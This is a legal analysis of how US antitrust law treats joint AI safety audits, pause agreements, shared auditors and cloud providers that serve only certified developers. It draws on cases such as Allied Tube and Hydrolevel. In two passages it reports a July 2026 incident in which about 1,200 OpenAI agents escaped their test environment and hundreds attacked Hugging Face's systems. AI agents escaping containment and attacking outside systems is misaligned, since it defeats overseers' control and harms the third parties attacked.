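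The New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone wires to Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas. It gave him no notice or hearing and refused to tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the US Supreme Court said that this would ordinarily be a per se unlawful boycott. A federal statute required the Exchange to regulate its members, which might have justified the exclusion, but nothing in the statute justified doing it without a hearing. AI developers have no comparable statute, so *Silver* does not establish that a fair procedure would make it lawful for them to exclude a competitor, although lawyers sometimes read the case that way.

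The law became more favorable to private groups with *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing. The expelled retailer could still buy at the members' price but lost its share of the profits. The Court refused to apply the per se rule. The boycotts it had previously condemned under that rule had typically cut a competitor off from a supply, facility or market it needed, often through firms with a dominant position, and without a plausible claim to make the market more efficient. Unless the group has market power or exclusive access to something essential for competition, a plaintiff must prove its case under the rule of reason. The Court also held that the lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion unlawful.

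*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how competitors can capture a safety standard. A private association of fire-safety experts and companies published a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted into law. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, asked the association to approve its product, and an expert panel agreed. The steel-conduit industry recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval at the annual meeting, where group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

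A jury awarded the plastic-conduit maker $3.8 million, before trebling. The steel company argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law protects, but the Supreme Court rejected that defense. The Court recognized that private safety standards can help competition if experts set them on the merits and the procedure prevents interested members from biasing the outcome. It added that joint efforts to enforce a standard face closer scrutiny than an agreement on what the standard should be. An agreement on a common audit standard would therefore face less scrutiny than a joint refusal to deal with companies that haven't met it.

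### The safety defense, step by step

Developers that excluded D would want to justify themselves on grounds of safety. Their argument would look roughly like this:

1. A frontier model can injure many people who never bought it or accepted the risk.
2. Competition makes such injuries more likely, because a developer that stops to fix a problem loses ground to one that doesn't.
3. Buyers cannot verify safety claims, so they don't reward the more careful company.
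4. An independent audit would show them which claims are true.
5. Developers will not accept the cost and delay of a serious audit unless their competitors do too.
6. An agreement to require audits is therefore a reasonable restraint of trade.

The second premise has decent evidence behind it. Felstead quotes a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and wrote that even if one laboratory wants to develop AI responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up". But the premise is almost useless in court because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap work, making bridges and buildings dangerous. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the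 basic policy of the Sherman Act".

The Court held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and that an industry that wants an exception should ask Congress for one. It did not find that the engineers were wrong about the danger, so developers could present overwhelming evidence that competition makes AI less safe and still lose. A judge who accepted their argument would have to let the makers of any hazardous product decide how much competition is safe, though the rule seems harsh if the danger is real.

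Premises three and four support a different defense, that an audit makes competition work better. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), dentists had restricted one another's advertising of prices and quality. A 5–4 majority refused to condemn the rules after only a brief look, because patients have trouble judging such claims and the restrictions might have protected them from misleading ones. An audit arguably helps buyers more than an advertising restriction does, because it gives them information rather than removing it. Brundage and colleagues' warning about a careless developer that makes the same claims while spending less fits this defense well.

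The strength of the defense depends on the audit. A certificate based on narrow tests might reassure buyers who ought to stay worried, in which case the fourth premise fails. Voluntary commitments also cast doubt on the fifth premise. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without an agreement, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces the post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. If developers accept deep audits voluntarily, they can hardly claim that they need to boycott D to make audits possible. They could reply that commitments made in a month of intense publicity may not last, and that D has made none.

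A larger difficulty is that the information defense doesn't address the first premise. If an audit found that D's model could help someone build a biological weapon, a software company that wanted the model for writing code might buy it anyway, because the company would suffer almost none of the harm from an attack. Informing buyers would therefore not protect the victims. Protecting them is the most serious reason for requiring audits, but courts have been unwilling to weigh it. The reason courts will accept relates mainly to risks that buyers already care about.

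### Which test applies to an audit rule

The dentists in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), who jointly refused to give insurers X-rays, also said they were protecting patients. Insurers wanted the X-rays to check whether treatment had been necessary, and the dentists argued that insurers would misread them and refuse to pay for needed care. The Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule, which it said courts had generally limited to boycotts in which firms with market power pressure suppliers or customers to avoid a competitor. The dentists still lost because they had withheld a service that customers wanted and showed no convincing benefit that outweighed this.

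*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* supports developers that publish audit results, because this gives customers more information, but it counts against developers that remove unaudited models from the market. Telling buyers that a developer has no audit leaves the choice to them. Preventing them from buying its models assumes that they would choose badly, and the Supreme Court rejected that assumption when the dentists made it about insurers.

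*NCAA v. Alston* (2021) concerned limits that American universities had agreed, through the NCAA, which governs college sports, on what they could give student athletes. The Court did not apply the per se rule, because a sports league needs some common rules to exist. It unanimously refused to relax the ordinary rule of reason just because the universities claimed to be serving social goals beyond profit. But it accepted that the league could defend its rules by showing that fans valued amateur sport, and it said that firms don't have to use the least restrictive means imaginable.

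The trial judge in *Alston* had left limits on pay unrelated to education in place while striking down limits on education-related benefits, and the Supreme Court upheld the part that the NCAA had appealed. A judge could divide an audit agreement in the same way, allowing the common standard and prohibiting the boycott. Applying these cases to the four promises gives roughly the following:

| Promise | What customers could lose | Most likely treatment | The developers' best answer |
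|---|---|---|---|
| To be audited oneself | Very little | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Everyone may do more than the minimum |
| To use a common standard | Some variety in how developers prove safety | Rule of reason, with attention to who wrote it | Buyers can compare audited models |
| To pause after a failed audit | Earlier access to better models | Serious risk of the per se rule | The pause is needed for a genuine joint safety project |
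| To deny business to unaudited firms | A competitor | Per se rule if the group controls something essential, otherwise rule of reason | The excluded firm can still compete, and the standard is fair |

The first two rows apply only if the developers do nothing else under cover of the agreement, such as exchanging release dates or prices. Information might also pass between them through a shared auditor, which is a separate problem.

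### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to the National Law Review, the one-page document describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems found. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

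The Accord is voluntary. It carries no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it, and creates no government certificate. Trump called it "morally binding", but a moral obligation doesn't support an enforcement action, though a company's public promise might still become enforceable in other ways. According to the Accord's text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time".

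A voluntary commitment can still be an agreement under Section 1. The agreement does not have to be a binding contract, and executives have broken the law through informal understandings that no court would have enforced. The joint commitment signed by the six companies is good evidence of some kind of agreement, but its terms help them. As the National Law Review describes it, the Accord contains a promise to be audited and a promise to start work on common standards, with no duty to pause and no refusal to deal with anyone else. A court would very probably apply the rule of reason, and a challenger would struggle to show any harm to competition so far.

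The harm could come later, from the regular meetings. The Accord leaves open the auditors' qualifications, independence and testing methods. If the signatories settle these questions among themselves, D will have had no say in a standard that its customers may come to expect. *Allied Tube* suggests precautions such as giving independent experts the decisive vote and letting outsiders take part. The signatories could also keep written reasons for each requirement, which would help if D later claimed that a requirement served only to raise its costs.

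Nvidia's signature may also matter because Nvidia sells the chips that the other signatories and many smaller developers depend on. Google, too, rents out computing power. In *Radiant Burners*, the gas utilities belonged to the association that ran the tests. If the signatories adopted a common standard and Nvidia then agreed with them to stop supplying developers who failed it, D could make nearly the same complaint as the burner company. The Accord does not commit Nvidia to do that.

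### Agreements to audit and agreements to pause

An audit requirement can easily become an agreement to pause. Amodei's essay proposed that, in a step after embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits. Holland & Knight suggest this could work through capability checkpoints. For example, a model that can break into software at a certain rate would need specified safety certifications before its developer could train it further or release it. The certification is an audit, but the developers would also have agreed in advance to stop if they failed to get it. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination might need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

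Audit agreements and pause agreements differ legally in who decides what happens after a bad report. Under an audit agreement, each developer decides for itself whether to delay its model, while under a pause agreement it has given that decision to the group. A developer bound only by an audit agreement may lose customers if it publishes a bad report and releases the model anyway, but that is ordinary competition. Holland & Knight make a similar comparison between a promise to "collectively slow capability development" and a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

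The firm thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save a pause that a court regards as a naked restraint, meaning one with no purpose except suppressing competition. A developer could fairly object that a pause after a specific failed test obviously has another purpose. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason even to limits on how many football games universities could televise, because a sports league cannot offer its product without some cooperation, but it still struck the limits down. Developers would find it harder to get rule-of-reason review, since each can build a model without the others.

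A safer way for a developer to make a pause credible, compared with agreeing on one with competitors, is to write its own stopping rule into the safety framework that Illinois will require from 2028 and have its auditor check whether it followed the rule. Breaking the rule would expose the developer to state penalties, and no competitor would have promised anything. But a developer that pauses alone may fall behind one that doesn't, which is why some people want a joint pause. The law does little to solve that problem, because each developer is free to stop but takes a legal risk if it asks the others to stop too.

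In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead argues that a promise only to stop competing might count as a decision OpenAI made alone. But assistance would need the other company's consent, and the two would then have an agreement under which one of them leaves the market.

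### The lawsuit over the alleged slowdown

On September 18, 2026, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paid subscribers nationwide and allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) cites the case, along with claims over shared pricing software, as evidence that AI remains central to antitrust scrutiny of technology companies.

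The alleged agreement formed mostly on September 12. Amodei published his essay that day, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

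According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing on a slower pace. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The lawsuit therefore challenges an alleged pause agreement and concerns audits only incidentally.

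In a post on September 12, Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to independent evaluators, which shows why pacing and audits are difficult to separate in practice. A court could treat the commitment to evaluators as a company copying a competitor's good idea, which is lawful. The statement about pacing is more useful to the plaintiffs. So is Altman's later remark, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence", although he may have meant safety checks, since he had just been discussing safety requirements.

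The plaintiffs must first show an agreement. Competitors may watch one another and make similar decisions, and under *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) a complaint must contain facts that suggest more than parallel conduct. A recent ruling about oil producers gives the plaintiffs some encouragement. GT's *Competition Currents* (2026) reports that on August 31 a federal court in New Mexico largely refused to dismiss claims that shale oil companies had coordinated production cuts. The judge said a conspiracy could be inferred from market conditions together with the companies' production decisions, communications and public statements.

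The oil plaintiffs, however, identified contacts that went beyond the usual exchange of industry information. Supportive posts on one day are weaker evidence, especially if the companies did not change their plans because of one another. OpenAI can also argue that it had its own reason to slow down. It had already paused some training after the July incident in which about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped their test environment and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

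Proving a loss may be even harder. The subscribers would have to show how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, and what the difference was worth. If they could, the damages might be large. Suppose 20 million people paid $20 a month, and a three-month slowdown reduced the value of what they received in that time by 5%. Their loss would be $60 million. Trebling would raise this to $180 million, and each defendant would be liable for the full amount.

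SpaceXAI wanted to leave the joint case and invoked arbitration, a private procedure that often prevents customers from suing as a group. The plaintiffs opposed this on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16 the judge had denied SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't determine whether the companies agreed on anything or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

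### Developer D against its rivals

Suppose that five larger developers adopt a common audit standard and agree not to do business with any developer that fails it. Some of them own data centers and run online marketplaces where companies buy AI models. D refuses the audit, loses its listings and then loses a contract for computing power. D sues all five under Section 1. Calling their conduct a boycott won't be enough to win, and the outcome would turn on facts such as these:

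- **Whether they agreed on the refusal.** Minutes of a meeting or a signed pledge would make this easy to prove. Five separate decisions, taken months apart and for different stated reasons, might defeat the claim immediately.
- **What D can no longer get.** If the five control 80% of the suitable computing capacity and D can't find a replacement, D can argue for the per se rule. If D can move to another supplier in a month, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* points to the rule of reason.
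- **Whether they put pressure on others.** A rival that won't license its own software to D does limited damage. An agreement to cut off any independent cloud provider that serves D is much closer to the boycotts that courts condemn without further inquiry.
- **Who wrote the standard.** D's case is strong if employees of the five wrote it and copied one member's internal procedures. It is weaker if outside experts decided, smaller developers could vote, and some of the five had to change their own practices to pass.
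- **Whether D had another way to comply.** A fair standard would let D use a different qualified auditor, or reach the same level of safety by a different method. The year that D would need to rebuild its systems looks like an unnecessary burden if its existing systems already control the risk.
- **How they treated D.** A hearing and an appeal would not make the exclusion lawful, and their absence would not make it unlawful. But a group that refuses to explain a failed audit invites the suspicion that it has no good explanation.
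- **What happened to customers.** If the rule of reason applies, D will have to prove harm to buyers. Evidence that buyers trust audited models more and use them more would help the five.
- **Whether publishing the results would have been enough.** If customers could simply have seen that D had no audit, D will argue that the boycott was unnecessary.

D's real reason for refusing the audit would not affect liability under the per se rule, because the dress manufacturers' guild could not defend its boycott by proving that the copyists were in the wrong. It could matter a good deal under the rule of reason. If the five could prove that D had made false safety claims that the audit would have exposed, this would be some of the best evidence they could offer that the standard helped buyers choose.

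## Approved-auditor lists and auditors shared by rivals

An audit requirement that is lawful in itself can still restrict competition through the choice of auditor. If developers may use only the firms on a short list, every other auditor loses the work and the listed firms can charge more. If several rivals use the same auditor, it will have information about each of them that would be valuable to the others.

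### Who could do the audits in 2026

Both problems are worse when auditors are scarce. There is no official count of the organizations able to audit a frontier developer, and California's auditor register does not become compulsory until 2029. Indirect evidence suggests there are very few. OpenAI's four outside assessors cover different topics, so they don't compete for the same audit. The EU's Code of Practice also allows for a shortage by making an exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator.

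Auditors can have financial ties to the developers they audit or to those developers' rivals. Illinois lets a developer pay its own auditor. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Anthropic invested in 2025 in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, and if Anthropic still holds that stake, it partly owns a firm that assesses its competitor. The Illinois rule on financial interests would probably bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, but it does not clearly bar Goodfire from auditing OpenAI.

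At a panel on December 1, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said that his state's lawmakers were considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure. Taking the choice of auditor away from developers would reduce these conflicts of interest, but someone else would then have to decide who may audit.

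### Closed lists and named auditors

If competing developers draw up a list together, the list is an agreement under Section 1. An auditor left off the list has a more direct complaint than D because it loses business immediately. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and ask whether the list raised prices or lowered quality for developers that need audits.

Delays could harm developers more than the price of audits. Suppose 12 developers each need an annual audit, and the list has three auditors that can each finish three audits a year. Three developers would not get an audit that year. If D could not release its next model without a certificate, a month's wait would cost it about $42 million on the earlier estimate, or 70 times the price of a $600,000 audit.

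A company that sells something D needs might go further and name the one auditor it will accept. This may be tying, which means selling one product only to buyers who also take a second. Computing power could be the tying product and the audit the tied product. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test in *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 v. Hyde* (1984). A hospital near New Orleans let only one firm of anesthesiologists work in its operating rooms, and it turned away Edwin Hyde, a qualified anesthesiologist from outside the firm. Hyde sued. To have a tying arrangement condemned per se, a plaintiff must show:

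- **Separate products.** The question is whether buyers want to choose the two products separately, even if one is useless without the other. A developer that can hire its own auditor has no difficulty here.
- **Power over the tying product.** The seller must be able to force buyers to accept something they would refuse in a competitive market.
- **Lost sales for others.** The arrangement must close off a substantial volume of business to competing sellers of the tied product.

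Hyde lost because the hospital lacked the necessary market power. About 70% of patients living in the parish went to other hospitals, so patients who disliked the arrangement could go elsewhere. His claim also failed under the rule of reason because he had no evidence that the contract had affected price or quality.

D's tying claim requires that other sellers lose sales. As the Court explained, forcing a buyer to take something it would not have bought from anyone takes no business from other sellers. A developer that refuses every audit is such a buyer, so its claim should fail however powerful the supplier is. This changes in 2028, when Illinois will require D to hire an auditor. If a supplier then accepts only one named firm, D may drop the auditor it would have chosen, and that auditor loses a sale.

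The hospital also received half of the anesthesia fees, after a deduction for unpaid bills. Several appeals courts require the seller in a tying case to have this kind of financial interest in the tied product. A supplier would therefore have an additional defense if it earned nothing from the auditor's fees, but not if it owned part of the auditor.

Accepting any auditor that meets published criteria removes most of this risk, provided that new firms can meet those criteria in practice. A rule requiring five previous frontier audits would admit only the firms already doing them. It would be fairer to require what the work needs, such as skilled testers and secure handling of model weights, and to let newcomers qualify through a supervised first audit. The body that approves auditors should not also sell audits. EU judges considered this kind of conflict in a case about a Portuguese accountants'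 body that both approved and sold compulsory training.

There are reasonable arguments for keeping the list short. If developers can choose any auditor, auditors may compete by being lenient, and each extra firm with access to model weights gives thieves another target. Defendants could raise both points under the rule of reason. D would answer that inspecting auditors' work and removing the bad ones would achieve much the same result while excluding fewer firms.

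### Information that passes through a shared auditor

Competitors can break Section 1 by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes gave one another their latest price to a named customer on request. They accounted for about 90% of shipments from plants in the southeastern United States. They had not agreed on prices, but each answered expecting answers later, which was enough to prove that they had acted together. A company that knew a rival's price usually matched it, and the Court concluded that the exchange had weakened price competition. Justice Fortas joined the majority but wrote that such exchanges are not unlawful per se, and courts have generally applied the rule of reason since.

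After the ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina barred the companies in *United States v. Container Corp. of America* (1970) from exchanging customer-specific prices if the exchange was meant to stabilize prices or had that effect. By contrast, flooring manufacturers had won in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925), where their association widely published statistics that did not identify individual members' transactions.

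Sending the information through an outside firm does not make the exchange lawful. In *Todd v. Exxon Corp.* (2001), an employee alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had shared pay data to hold salaries down. The companies sent the data to a consulting firm, Towers Perrin, which analyzed and returned it, sometimes in subsets covering as few as three companies. Their staff also met at least three times a year to discuss current and future salary budgets. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit let the claim go ahead, ruling only on the complaint. Secrecy counted against the companies, and Judge Sonia Sotomayor, quoted in PLANSPONSOR's *Salary Data Practices Fuel Antitrust Lawsuit*, said that showing employees the data could have reduced any harm.

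An AI auditor could pass on release dates, unreleased capabilities or plans for computing power. Suppose it tests a rival's model and tells D that the rival will have nothing comparable ready before summer. D can then postpone its own release, or keep its prices up, without worrying about losing customers. The auditor can also reveal information by accident. If it mentions to D that its staff are busy with a pre-release test in March, D may be able to work out whose release is coming.

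If an auditor accidentally leaked one developer's information to another, the developer whose information leaked might sue the auditor for breaking a promise of confidentiality, but the leak would not make the developers conspirators. The antitrust risk begins when developers know that the auditor shares what it learns and keep using that auditor because they want their rivals' information in return.

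Lawsuits over shared pricing software are the closest modern comparison. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that competing landlords supplied confidential data and received recommendations based on one another's data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, any confidential data RealPage used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. But sharing a supplier is not enough for liability. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim about Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information.

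An auditor normally recommends safety improvements, not prices, so a plaintiff would find it harder to show that customers lost anything. But an auditor may see far more than a software supplier, especially at AAL-3, where it follows training runs and releases as they happen. The RealPage remedy would not work there because an auditor can't judge a new model from year-old data, so the controls have to apply to the information the auditor passes on.

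### The mutual auditor

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes an auditor that would deliberately pass some information between rivals. In one version of the scheme, each developer signs a separate contract with the same "mutual auditor", which tests all their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. The auditor then notifies the other developers, which must also pause certain work.

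Felstead's concern that a joint pause restricts output also applies to this cross-commitment, and using separate contracts offers little protection. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same demands in a letter naming all eight, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among the distributors from how they complied. A developer would be very unlikely to promise to stop because of a competitor's failed test unless it expected that competitor to promise the same.

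Felstead thinks an independent auditor and tests that leave no room for discretion could support an argument for applying the rule of reason. They would also make it harder to claim that the auditor favored someone. But customers might still lose access to a model that had passed its own tests. Supporters of the scheme could reply that a failure in one model may reveal a danger that the tests missed in similar ones.

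That reply justifies a warning more clearly than it does a compulsory pause. The auditor could describe the hazard and the test that found it without identifying the developer or revealing its plans. Each company could then retest its own model and decide what to do. With so few developers, the others might still work out which one was involved, particularly if one suddenly postponed a release, but the developers would not have agreed to pause together.

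### How a safety-standards body became liable

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit, writes safety codes largely through volunteers from industry and government. By the time of *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), 46 states had adopted its boiler code. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell too low. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated sales of these devices for decades. Hydrolevel entered the market in the mid-1960s with a probe that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, to avoid needless shutdowns when the water surged. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, a longstanding M&M customer.

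John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met its chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin drafted an inquiry asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. M&M mailed it under another executive's name, and ASME's staff routinely forwarded it to Hardin.

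So Hardin answered a letter he had helped write. He treated his reply as "unofficial" to avoid putting it to the full subcommittee, and an ASME employee signed it on the society's stationery without checking it. The reply warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during a delay. It did not mention that a device mounted high enough could still cut off the fuel in time despite the delay. M&M's salespeople used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

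Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later and demanded a correction. By then James was, or was about to become, the subcommittee's chairman. ASME replied in June 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested, and customers remained wary. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated, failed to discover James's part in the original inquiry, and concluded that its officials had acted properly. His role became public only after he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage value.

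M&M and the insurer settled for $725,000 and $75,000 respectively. ASME went to trial and lost. The initial judgment was more than $7 million, and ASME's annual budget was just over $12 million. The Supreme Court upheld its liability 6–3, although only five justices accepted the full reasoning. They relied on apparent authority, the rule that an organization is liable for the acts of people whom outsiders reasonably believe to be speaking for it. ASME was liable even though it had not benefited from the scheme. The majority reasoned that if ASME could escape liability by not knowing what its volunteers did, it would have every incentive not to find out. After a retrial on damages, ASME settled for $4.75 million.

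Justice Powell objected in dissent that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the society to a crippling penalty. His objection to the penalty had some merit, because the companies that stood to gain from the fraud settled for far less. But the threat of liability improved ASME's procedures. ASME began publishing its interpretations, and the additional review found a few that needed technical corrections.

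A similar scheme would be easy to carry out in an AI audit body. A standard might require a developer to stop dangerous answers before users receive them in full. D's monitoring system might read several sentences before intervening, because it would otherwise block many harmless answers. A rival's employee, on loan to the audit body, could then send an "informal" email stating that monitors must intervene immediately, and the rival's sales staff could show it to D's customers. D could sue the audit body as well as the rival, even if the body's directors had never seen the email. Paying a $7.5 million judgment would take the fees from at least 12 AAL-1 audits.

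A body is not automatically liable under *Hydrolevel* for failing a competitor of one of its experts. The Court noted that no one in the case was challenging a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety considerations. An auditor that honestly found D's monitor too slow would have a much better defense if it could show how it reached that decision.

### Safeguards that would reduce the risk

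An auditor that serves several developers can protect their confidential information by using separate teams. People auditing one developer should not work on a rival's audit at the same time or have access to its files, and they should wait some months before switching. This is expensive when experts are scarce. If an auditor has only one specialist in biological weapons, that person can still test several developers' models without knowing their release dates or computing budgets.

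Reports that circulate among developers should combine results and leave out future plans. Combining results may not hide much, though. If a report gives the average for three companies, each can use its own figure to work out the average of the other two. US antitrust agencies once treated certain surveys as safe if they covered at least five companies, used data more than three months old and gave no company more than a quarter of the weight in any statistic. They withdrew that guidance in 2023. Frontier developers would struggle to meet those conditions anyway, because a few companies account for so much of the market. Publishing the findings would at least give customers the same information as the developers.

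People with ties to developers can still be useful. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) supports letting interested parties help write standards if committees balance competing interests and members disclose their own. Disclosure alone would not have been enough at ASME, where everyone could know that James worked for M&M. An M&M executive later praised his skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favor of the company's products. Developers' employees might therefore advise on test methods but take no part in auditing a competitor or in answering questions about how the standard applies to it. The law firm Venable (2002) similarly advises that an association's own staff, not volunteers employed by its members, should handle the raw data from industry surveys.

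D also needs a quick appeal to people who have no stake in a competing developer or in the original finding. They should find out who asked the question that led to the finding, which ASME's investigators failed to do. If D wins, the audit body should send the correction to everyone who received the original finding, as Hydrolevel had asked ASME to do, because a private apology to D would leave its customers with the uncorrected version.

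## Certification required by a cloud provider

Most frontier developers rent at least some of their computing power. A cloud provider could therefore make audits compulsory for its frontier developer customers by renting only to certified developers, without any law or agreement among rival developers. Large computing contracts are usually confidential, so it is unclear whether a major provider already requires a frontier safety audit. In the United States, such a rule would usually be lawful unless the provider had monopoly power or adopted it jointly with others.

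### The freedom to choose customers

The usual starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919). Colgate, a soap maker, told wholesalers and shops what to charge for its products and stopped supplying those that charged less. The government prosecuted it under the Sherman Act. The Court upheld the dismissal of the indictment because it read the indictment as not accusing Colgate of binding anyone by contract. A private firm that does not intend to create or maintain a monopoly may choose its customers and announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. A cloud provider without that intent could announce that it will serve only certified developers, and it would not have to prove that certification improves safety.

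In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), usually called *Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave reasons for protecting a firm's freedom to choose whom it deals with. Federal law required Verizon, the main local telephone company in New York, to share its network with competitors, but it had left many of their orders unfilled. Verizon paid $3 million to the Treasury and became liable to competitors for $10 million. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, then sued Verizon under Section 2 of the Sherman Act.

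All nine justices rejected the claim. Three did so only because the law firm was a customer of the injured competitor, a problem D would not have if it sued over its own exclusion. The other six held that Verizon's conduct was not monopolization. They reasoned that forced sharing can discourage investment, that courts are bad at setting prices and terms, and that making competitors negotiate can help them collude.

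### When a refusal breaks Section 2

To win a monopolization claim against a single provider, D would first have to identify a market for a product that has no good substitute, such as computing power suitable for frontier models. D would then have to prove that the provider has monopoly power in that market, that the provider gained or kept this power by excluding competitors, and that D's loss results from the harm to competition.

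D could also claim attempted monopolization. It would have to show exclusionary conduct, a specific intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability that the attempt would succeed.

Courts rarely treat a refusal to sell as unlawful exclusion, but the Supreme Court did so in two leading cases. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), an electricity company refused to sell wholesale power to towns that wanted to replace its service with their own systems. It also refused to carry power the towns bought elsewhere. The company said it needed its lines for its own customers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Court noted that no engineering factors prevented the company from supplying the towns, and concluded that it had refused solely to protect its monopoly.

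The other case, *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), involved a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen. For years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, but it repeatedly demanded more of the proceeds and then canceled the ticket. The smaller company in effect offered to buy the larger one's tickets at full retail price, and the larger company refused even that. A jury could infer that the larger company was giving up short-term profit to weaken its competitor over the long run.

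In *Trinko*, the Court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2 liability. It stressed that Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily and that nobody could buy the disputed services on the open market. D would have a stronger case than the *Trinko* plaintiff on the second point, because cloud providers sell computing power to the public. Its case would also be stronger on the first point if it had been a customer for years and the provider suddenly ended a profitable contract.

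But the inference in *Aspen Skiing* depends on the defendant losing money by refusing. If AI chips are scarce, a provider that turns D away can rent the same chips to someone else at the same price, so its refusal costs it almost nothing and is weak evidence of its motives. The provider might also have a good reason to give up the sale. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a provider could reasonably worry that a poorly controlled model might attack its other customers.

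D would also have trouble getting the remedy it needs. The majority in *Trinko* said that courts should not impose a duty to deal that they cannot adequately supervise. An order to supply D would have to set the price, the number of chips and D's place in the queue. A court could award damages without deciding all this, but by then D might have gone out of business for lack of computing power.

D might instead argue that computing power is an "essential facility". Some lower courts have held that a monopolist must share something that competitors need and cannot practically duplicate, if sharing is feasible. The Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that it had never recognized this doctrine, and it declined to adopt or reject it. The Court added that the doctrine serves no purpose where access exists, so D would lose this argument if another provider would serve it. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024)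 criticizes the decision for deferring to monopolists and for casting doubt on the doctrine's survival. That criticism might persuade a future court, but D would be unwise to rely on it.

### How much of the market the providers control

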